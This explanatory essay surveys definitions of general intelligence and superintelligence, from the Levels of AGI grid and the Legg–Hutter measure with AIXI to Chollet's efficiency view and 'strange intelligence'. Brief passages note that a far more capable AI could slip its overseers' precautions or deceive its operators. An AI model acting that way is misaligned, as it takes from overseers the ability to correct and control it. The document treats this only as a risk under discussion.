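# General intelligence, superintelligence and the range of possible minds

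## What general intelligence and superintelligence mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains rather than in one narrow task. Humans are the only example that everybody accepts. A superintelligence would be an intellect that far exceeds humans in virtually all domains, and none exists. Together, these terms raise the questions of what separates a generally intelligent mind from a superintelligent one and how far possible minds, evolved or engineered, can differ from human minds and from one another.

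Both questions matter to the argument over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), because nearly everything people know about intelligent behaviour comes from watching humans. People extrapolate from this one kind of mind when they expect an advanced AI system to share human common sense or to be constrained by the institutions that restrain clever people. The system might be so much more capable than its overseers that their precautions fail to constrain it, or it might work so differently that comparisons with humans mislead even where its ability is modest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Google DeepMind, warns that intuitions drawn from human intelligence often fail for advanced AIs, partly because a program, unlike a brain, can move to a faster machine and run in as many copies as its owners can afford. Extrapolating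 from humans can also make AI seem more dangerous, as when people fear that capable machines will crave status the way ambitious people do.

### Breadth and height

"More intelligent" can mean that a system handles a wider range of domains (breadth) or that it does better in them, measured against human performance (height). In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind call these generality and performance and lay them out as a grid. In the grid, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and ASI for artificial superintelligence. The grid's examples date from September 2023.

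| Level | Height | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | online piecework by humans |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT ("Emerging AGI") |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | smart speakers | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers | none yet |
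| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none yet (this cell is ASI) |

A calculator does arithmetic better than any human but can do nothing else. On performance alone it would rank at the top, and Morris and colleagues place it at Level 0 only because they do not count it as AI. AlphaFold is nearly as narrow. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, and does so better than the world's top scientists. A median adult can do an enormous range of tasks with middling performance. An AGI would perform at roughly human level across a similar range, and a superintelligence would perform across that whole range as well as AlphaFold does at its one task.

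Morris and colleagues base their percentiles only on adults who have the skill in question, so they compare a system's English prose with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The median adult speaks few languages and cannot program. A system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks is therefore already well above any ordinary person in overall ability, which makes "median human level" a somewhat higher bar than it sounds.

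A general system's level depends on the minimum performance it reaches across most tasks. A Competent AGI has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks and may be Expert or even Superhuman on some of them. The tasks include metacognitive ones, especially learning new skills, since nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

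Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), use the same grid but divide breadth more finely. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary, either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. The objection seems fair, given the wide range between a system that only predicts protein structures and a person. But five degrees of breadth require an agreed list of tasks just as much as two do, and no such list exists.

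### How able an AGI has to be

Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with the Competent level in the grid. This usage is common and convenient, but other definitions are looser or stricter. Some researchers held in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGIs because they could discuss almost anything. Morris and colleagues reply that generality is not enough without reliable performance, which a model lacks if it can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong. OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition points to something measurable, but it leaves out abilities with no clear market price. It also encourages people to wait for actual deployment before calling a system AGI, and deployment can stall for legal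 or social reasons that have little to do with what the system can do.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose a different yardstick, the "well-educated adult", and turned it into a test battery. The battery rests on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew from over a century of test results by looking for scores that rise and fall together. It covers ten abilities:

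- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. Many of the items are things people do without noticing, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday.

On this battery, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both, but GPT-5's results still show how an average can conceal a gap. It earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile beside the total. *Definitional alignment before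 capability alignment* (2026) applies the point to public claims. Anyone who said that the systems of 2025 matched a well-educated adult was using a standard those systems failed, because it requires parity across the whole profile.

The battery has weaknesses besides the averaging. The equal weights are one choice among many, the examples assume English, and different graders can arrive at different scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticizes existing efforts in general for neither covering the full breadth of human cognition nor including robust comparisons with human performance. The second criticism applies here to some extent, since Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests made for people but leave the scoring to each grader's judgement. The "well-educated adult" standard is also higher than it sounds, because a perfect score means being highly proficient in all ten areas,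 which is much more than having a college degree.

The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues describes the abilities of one person and explicitly excludes a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that all educated people know between them. Other writers use AGI to mean that aggregate or something close to it. One definition collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks, and acknowledges that no human has this type of intelligence. Some writers therefore use AGI for what others call superintelligence, so two people can expect the same machines in the same years and still disagree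 by decades about when AGI will arrive.

### Superintelligence and the choice of opponent

Every definition of superintelligence requires very high ability across a wide range of tasks. The definitions differ on whether a system must outperform an average person, the best person, or a whole organisation.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that humans need ever make, provided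 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

This argument compares the machine with individual people, but computers are designed by teams. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) mentions that a new chip took about 400 engineers at the time. A machine that outperforms each of them would not necessarily outperform all 400 working together. To get from "better than any man" to "could design better machines", the argument must also assume that the machine is better by a very large margin, works faster, or exists in many copies. The last assumption is easy to accept for software, but it makes the argument depend on copying as well as intelligence.

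Bostrom, a philosopher, also used the best individual humans as the standard of comparison. His early definition describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them creative science, social skills and wisdom. It leaves open whether the intellect runs on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

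Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the wording that most people now quote. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on the subject, it requires an intellect to greatly exceed "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This wording omits the earlier comparison with the best brains, and "humans" could mean individuals or groups. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another of Bostrom's definitions, which again uses the "best current human minds" as the standard but requires superiority only in "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks notes that Bostrom concedes this definition is vague.

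Eliezer Yudkowsky makes "virtually all" more precise in *Superintelligent*, an entry for the reference site Arbital. He grades performance within a domain on five levels. Subhuman is worse than most humans, and par-human is about as good as most. Weakly superhuman is better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time. Strongly superhuman is better than all humans by a significant margin. Optimal means nobody could do better. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes optimal performance because some tasks leave no room to surpass humans. For example, no mind can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, so perfect play has to suffice.

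Yudkowsky adds two tests that compare a superintelligence with groups as well as individuals. The first is that its estimates should be efficient relative to "every human and human group", meaning that no person or group can predict which way they err. It may not know the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but anyone who predicts that it will guess 10% too low because hydrogen is light has overlooked that the superintelligence knows this too. The second is that it should not choose a plan if humans can see a better one. Suppose the system is trying to maximise U, and somebody predicts that it will follow the plan π₀. If a human can find another plan π₁ for which the expected value of U is higher, E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁], then the prediction is very probably wrong. The system might not choose π₁ either, since there may be a still better plan that no human has thought of.

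Superintelligence does not imply omniscience or unlimited power. Yudkowsky compares it to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot, but a flame-retardant suit still would not protect anyone from it.

Level 5 in the grid of Morris and colleagues is less demanding in one respect, because a system must outperform 100% of humans but can do so by any margin. They add that such a system might also do things that people cannot do at all, such as communicating with animals. Comparing the system with humans on these tasks is not useful, because the human score is zero.

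### The bar of 2026

Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts, rather than individuals, on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They chose this standard partly because a single AI system may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and it is hard to say whether that is one mind or many. Comparing the system with human collectives makes it unnecessary to decide. They also define the collective's performance as the best that well-coordinated people could achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a group of the ideal size, so the standard still works for tasks that Bostrom thought organisations were bad at.

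They illustrate the idea with a contest between an ASI and tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many people as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural artefacts, such as education and textbooks, that were available in 2010. An ASI would have to outperform groups like this reliably and in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which means a year at most.

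The definition needs a cutoff date, even if the one chosen looks arbitrary, because human ability depends on tools and accumulated knowledge and grows as they improve. Without a cutoff, humans could in the extreme case match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task, which would make the comparison useless. Limiting humans to 2010 technology and ten years rules this out because, in the authors' judgement, even tens of thousands of experts could not build an ASI from that starting point within the decade. Morris and colleagues left a smaller version of the problem open. They suggest that whether the humans in a comparison may use tools, including AI tools, might have to depend on the task, since a self-driving car should be compared with drivers who have modern safety aids.

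Genewein and colleagues considered another definition that needs no date. A system would count as ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of humans, so that people had nothing left to contribute. They call this "human obsolescence" and reject it. It sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one, because people using a strong AI as a tool might keep adding something long after the AI had surpassed every unaided institution. The term is also misleading, because even when humans can add no thinking of their own, they are still needed to use the system to produce things that humans find useful. The first objection seems stronger, since a better name would resolve the second.

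Nobody will ever run this contest, because one cannot recruit a research field, take away every tool invented since 2010 and wait ten years. The defence of these definitions is that they need only a large gap between AGI and ASI, not a sharp line. The informal terms are based on a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which treats intelligence as a continuum. There is a wide gap on that continuum between a median person and a whole research field working for a decade.

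### Before AGI, and between AGI and ASI

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI, unlike a median human, to be superhuman on many tasks from the start. A system becomes an AGI only when its weaker abilities reach human level, and by then its stronger ones have had time to go far beyond it. AISafety.info makes the same prediction. Progress towards AGI was already uneven in this way in 2025, when GPT-5 had perfect mathematics but no lasting memory.

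When a system becomes AGI or ASI is therefore a poor guide to when it becomes dangerous. Morris and colleagues place many concerns about existential risk at their two top levels, where a system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them. But they also worry about the order in which skills arrive, such as a strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues list an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, and another that can run sophisticated cyber campaigns against power grids, among the types that may come before AGI or after it. Yudkowsky thinks many or most of the problems in keeping AI systems to their intended goals should first appear before full superintelligence. He considers superintelligence usually sufficient to cause such problems but rarely necessary, and advises writers to name the particular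 ability that causes a problem.

Definitions differ on how to classify a system that is as good as a solid practising expert, and no better, in every field, from cardiology and tax law to structural engineering and Byzantine history. Some human surpasses it in each field, so it fails Good's test. Yet no person has ever had that combination of expertise, and the median human is nowhere near it. Genewein and colleagues say, without elaborating, that it would "arguably" be a form of artificial superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. In the grid of Morris and colleagues it is an Expert AGI. Keep the Future Human would call it "expert-competitive" and reserve full AGI for a system that equals the top experts. The system is superior to humans only in breadth, so definitions that look for superiority within each field have no settled place for it.

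### One system under several definitions

A hypothetical machine could outdo the best living person at every cognitive task by a wide margin while running as a single copy at about the pace of a human thinker. It would beat any individual, but it would lose to a research field of thirty thousand people with ten years to work on a problem that divides into thousands of parallel pieces, because it could not get through the work in that time.

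| Definition | Human opponent | Is the machine superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | any one person, however clever | Yes |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | Yes |
| Bostrom's book of 2014 | "humans" | Yes, unless the word includes groups |
| Morris and colleagues | every individual human | Yes, Level 5 |
| Yudkowsky | all humans, and human groups too for estimates and plans | Doubtful: it has the height, but a whole field may know better |
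| Keep the Future Human | collective human expertise | No, a full AGI |
| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of experts over ten years | No |

Small changes to the machine affect which definitions it meets. If its lead over the best humans becomes very small, it remains at Level 5 for Morris and colleagues, but it no longer "far" surpasses the best humans and would fail the definitions of Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If it keeps its wide lead and its owners buy enough hardware to run fifty thousand copies that cooperate well, it may meet the 2026 standard, although no single copy is more intelligent than before.

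## Measuring intelligence on a single scale

Definitions that compare a system with people need a human opponent and a list of tasks, and the one by Genewein and colleagues also needs a cutoff date. A mathematical measure could do without all of these. The best-known attempt is the Legg–Hutter score, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and replaced each part with something exact.

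### Agent, environment and reward

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. Its environment is whatever it interacts with. In each round, the environment produces an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

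The agent has to find out what its goal is, and it does this through the reward. Explaining the goal in words would limit the measure to agents that understand language. The reward works without language, just as a trainer can teach a dog a trick with treats. The agent always seeks as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it, so chess, a puzzle and a job are three different environments.

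Some agents do well early, while others do better later. One agent might earn a reward of 0.9 per round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing when to compare agents, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How each environment spreads its rewards over time then determines how much speed matters. The performance of an agent π in an environment μ is its expected total reward, V(π, μ), which lies between 0 and 1.

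### Complexity and the formula

The measure covers every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the list of results would reproduce them.

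An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit of complexity halves it. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people continue with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that people already regard a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence.

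Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment with an intricate structure is very easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The full formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V is the agent's success at its goal, the sum covers the wide range of environments, and the weights keep the total finite while favouring agents that make good use of simple patterns. The formula does not depend on how the agent works inside, so a huge table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well an agent performs.

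### A case with three environments

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. Suppose the list has three environments, A, B and C, with complexities 1, 2 and 3, and therefore weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

| Agent | Reward in A, B, C | Score | Score if A and C swap complexities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
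| Stronger generalist | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |

The generalist scores only slightly higher than the specialist, because the specialist happens to have mastered the environment with the most weight. A specialist in something complicated does far worse. Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They argue that it would score lower than a crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. A version that remembers two steps would do better, since it could learn to alternate between two actions, and one that also plans two steps ahead would surpass both. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human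 senses.

The last column of the table shows the scores when the complexities change. The complexities depend on the language the programs are written in, and a language with a built-in command for C makes C the simplest environment. In the theory, the language corresponds to a "reference machine", a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). The generalists' scores stay the same because they do equally well in every environment, while the specialist's falls to 0.125. These three agents keep their order, but a weak generalist earning 0.4 in every environment would score 0.35 on either machine, below the specialist on the original machine and above it on the new one.

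### AIXI, the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined in 2000. It works in four steps:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives each a starting probability according to its simplicity.
2. After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Hypotheses that predicted the result well gain probability, and those that ruled it out drop to zero. The weighted mixture of all that remain is its model of the world.
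3. For each available action, it works through every possible future, including its own later choices, and uses the mixture to calculate the expected total reward.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total, and then repeats the process from step 2.

If A, B and C were the only hypotheses, AIXI would start by giving them probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Suppose its first observation rules out A and fits B and C equally well. The probabilities of B and C are now 2/3 and 1/3. If going left gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in C, and going right does the opposite, AIXI goes left. It will try an unfamiliar action when the information is likely to lead to enough reward later, but it has no separate drive to explore.

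In this example AIXI gets nothing if the world is really C, and an agent that always goes right would beat it. This is consistent with AIXI's optimality. As Genewein and colleagues state it, no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the simplicity prior. AIXI need not be the best agent in any particular environment. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one at a time. Each time the player says "yes", he wins the note. By the thirteenth, an intelligent player expects this and says "yes", and the man shoots him. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might have said "no" and lived, but "yes" was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew.

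AIXI's top score is not very surprising, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI, and the agent and the measure use the same weights.

### What the scale adds to the distinction

On this scale, AGI and superintelligence are regions of one continuum with AIXI at its upper end. Genewein and colleagues define both terms only loosely. Any superintelligence that could be built would lie below AIXI and so fall short of perfection, but better ones would approximate AIXI more closely.

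AIXI is a learning algorithm, so for a fair comparison it should be compared with another learning algorithm, or with a trained system whose training data AIXI has also been given. Even then, a specialised system may score higher than AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it only as the set broadens towards all computable tasks.

The scale has an order and a top, but nobody has placed a median human or a research field on it. Their scores may also be much closer than one would expect. Suppose two agents both earn full reward in A and B, while in C one earns 0.1 and the other 0.9. Their scores are 0.7625 and 0.8625. If C had a complexity of 30 instead of 3, their scores would differ by less than a billionth. Most of the difference in ability between a research field and an ordinary person probably lies in complex environments like this, so a huge practical gap could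 barely change the score. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally, which seems right.

### Nobody can compute it

No program can calculate K for every input, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition, not a test. Mathematicians likewise define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and the definition is useful even though they can only check for some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, somebody could design a patterned sequence that passes them all.

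A practical test would have to sample environments and replace K with something computable, such as a measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness attempted such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The C-test, an older, related test, uses sequence puzzles of known complexity, such as "a, d, g, j", which continues with m. Legg and Hutter object mainly that the test-taker only predicts and never acts. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) revives the C-test for abilities beyond the human level, with a large language model as the reference machine.

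AIXI is uncomputable too, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score. When later rewards count for less and less, an agent can do this by copying AIXI's first k actions from a stored table, for a large enough k. The proof gives no practical way to find those actions. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that approach AIXI as computing power grows, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

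### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change agents' rankings but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. But the constant is in the exponent of an environment's weight, so an interpreter of only 10 bits can change that weight by a factor of about 1,000.

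Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior can make AIXI perform badly. For any computable policy, however foolish, they constructed a "dogmatic" prior that gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. With this prior, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. Experience never corrects the belief, because an agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see if there were no penalty for deviating. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, so does AIXI, which is worse than random guessing.

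The score has the same problem. For any version of AIXI, Leike and Hutter can put nearly all the weight on a world where its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. That AIXI then scores close to 0, while agents that start differently score close to 1. With other weights, an agent that does nothing scores near the top. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

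Leike and Hutter agree that these contrived machines should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and a standard one can each run the other using a short interpreter, but someone must still choose the standard machine. The requirement may also exclude few dogmatic machines. By Leike and Hutter's bound, running the ordinary machine on a dogmatic one with ε = 0.001 takes only 10 extra bits, and the interpreter in the other direction is shorter when the dogma is simple. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial answer that if some class of machines is especially suitable for prediction, that class cannot allow arbitrary weights.

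Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. Leike and Hutter describe one such agent, BayesExp, whose average performance converges to the best achievable from its current situation, whichever reference machine is used. This guarantee is weak, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where its actions no longer make any difference. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

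The objection is serious for anyone who wants to rank agents by their exact scores. It matters less when comparing a narrow system with one that does well almost everywhere, because an agent that performs equally well in every environment keeps its score when the weights change, as in the toy case. But no agent does equally well in all computable environments, so the comparison still assumes a reasonable choice of machine.

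### An agent outside its world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating him. AIXI likewise assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, but a real AI system runs on hardware that can break or be altered. AIXI is also uncomputable and considers only computable environments, so its hypotheses contain neither itself nor another AIXI.

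The most direct remedy is to let the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent, "joint AIXI", and found that it can fail to learn a world in which the reward equals the agent's last action. This failure requires a specially chosen sequence of actions, which the agent might never take on its own. A standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic computable environment, but whether it can learn environments that involve chance is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which uses an idealised device, a "reflective oracle", to reason about agents as powerful as itself. Its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

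*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to several agents that all model themselves as part of one universe. This creates a circular problem. To predict another agent, an agent needs to include that agent's policy among its hypotheses. But adding the policy changes its own best response, which may then be missing from the other agent's hypotheses, and adding that response restarts the problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

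Embedded agents behave differently from AIXI. When an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, standard game theory recommends betrayal, because neither player's choice affects the other's. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so it can have reason to cooperate. Genewein and colleagues regard this work on embedded agents as addressing both of AIXI's blind spots. It answers the objection that the theory has no place for agents inside the world, but it does not repair the original scale. The Legg–Hutter formula still treats the agent and the environment as separate, and no embedded agent can score higher than AIXI on it.

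### Worlds that matter to nobody

Most computable environments interest no one, and the simplest ones, which dominate the score, are more trivial than noughts and crosses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor seems better suited to guiding an agent's expectations than to weighting its score. An agent that does not know which world it is in may have good reason to expect a simple one, but it does not follow that success in simple worlds deserves more credit.

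Legg and Hutter have to weight tasks unequally, and their weights do not depend on any culture or species. They think the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to their measure because that theorem concerns averages that count all problems equally. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of present or future human interest. AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a strict limit, while a softer version would only give such tasks more weight. Both versions require someone to decide which tasks interest humans, although the formula was supposed to make a list of tasks unnecessary.

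### Chollet's alternative

A young child learns quickly but can do much less than an adult, so which of them is more intelligent depends on whether intelligence means ability or the capacity to acquire it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a given scope of tasks, taking account of its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience and how much the tasks differ from those it has met before. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) paraphrases this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

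Chollet's reason is that a system with unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge can become very good at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle a new one. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours of play and the other after ten thousand. Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent. The Legg–Hutter score also depends on learning speed, because slow learners miss out on reward while they learn, but it makes no deduction for built-in knowledge. The stored table that copies AIXI would therefore score almost as high as AIXI, but it would have almost no intelligence on Chollet's measure because it has learned nothing.

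Legg and Hutter had already excluded one kind of efficiency, the efficient use of computing resources, from the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. This does not quite answer Chollet, who is concerned with experience and built-in knowledge, not brain size. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) argues more directly that although efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence, the everyday notion of intelligence may not reduce to it.

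Chollet also defines his measure relative to a scope of tasks, and recommends comparing general AI with humans who have similar starting knowledge. This avoids averaging over worlds that matter to nobody, but gives up the universality that Legg and Hutter wanted. Chollet's measure also separates intelligence from superintelligence as most authors define it. A machine that outperformed human researchers in every field after practising each task for the equivalent of a million years would be superintelligent by its results, but could be less intelligent than a child by Chollet's measure.

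## Whether intelligence is one quantity or many

The Legg–Hutter score and Chollet's measure each give a mind a single number. People who call a machine "more intelligent than humans" usually picture a similar scale, with mice low down, people higher up and a superintelligence above them. If there is no such scale, it is unclear what it means for a machine to be more intelligent than humans, or why AI would have to pass through human level on its way to superintelligence.

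### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. But they deny that anyone can add up success across goals and environments without making arbitrary choices. Suppose one researcher lists every type of cognitive task, gives each a weight and calculates that a system's intelligence is 3.56. Another researcher could choose a different list and different weights, with equally good reasons, and get a very different number. The Legg–Hutter score has a formal version of this problem, since it depends on the choice of reference machine.

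Using humans as the standard of general intelligence does not help much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people revise the standard whenever a machine meets it, as they did with chess. The standard also favours whatever humans happen to be good at. Apes are bad at spelling but presumably have general intelligence too. Humans have a small working memory and cannot detect electric fields in water, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky.

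Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people do not recognise, sometimes within a single domain. Familiarity is a matter of degree. A dog's mind is more familiar to people than an octopus's, and an AI system is stranger than either because it shares neither their biology nor their evolutionary history. Their idea builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's "savant systems", which surpass people in some abilities and fall well short in others. Schneider warns that anyone who expects humanlike AI before superhuman AI might be caught off guard, because the humanlike stage may never come.

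If AI is strange in this way, single failures and single successes are both weak evidence about a system's general intelligence. Engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices and an image classifier still mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) in which the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see, whereas critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a language model has the other abilities that accompany such a score in people. This seems right for isolated results, but a system that failed at most ordinary tasks would still be less general than one that managed them.

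### Whether humans are specialists

The ladder also assumes that humans are a good example of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive in the physical world, and people then defined "general" by what they could do.

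Goldfeder and colleagues draw part of their evidence from Moravec's paradox, which is that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are much harder for computers than tasks people find hard, such as chess. They explain this by evolution, arguing that walking feels easy because survival depended on it, not because it is simple. The paradox is a problem for the idea of a single scale of ability, which requires the harder of two tasks to be harder for everyone.

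The other part is an argument about Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. People think he is good at chess because they compare him with other people. He is bad at it compared with the best computers, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. If even the best human, after a lifetime of specialising, does poorly at a task that is computationally easy, then humans cannot adapt to every task.

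Human performance in chess is far from the maximum, but this does not show that human intelligence is narrow. Breadth depends on how many different things a mind can learn, not on how well it does one of them. Evolution did not prepare people for chess, law or organic chemistry, so their ability to learn all three is some evidence of breadth.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human domain. It would be measured by how quickly it learns new skills. This avoids testing a system on an endless list of tasks and doesn't limit AI to imitating people.

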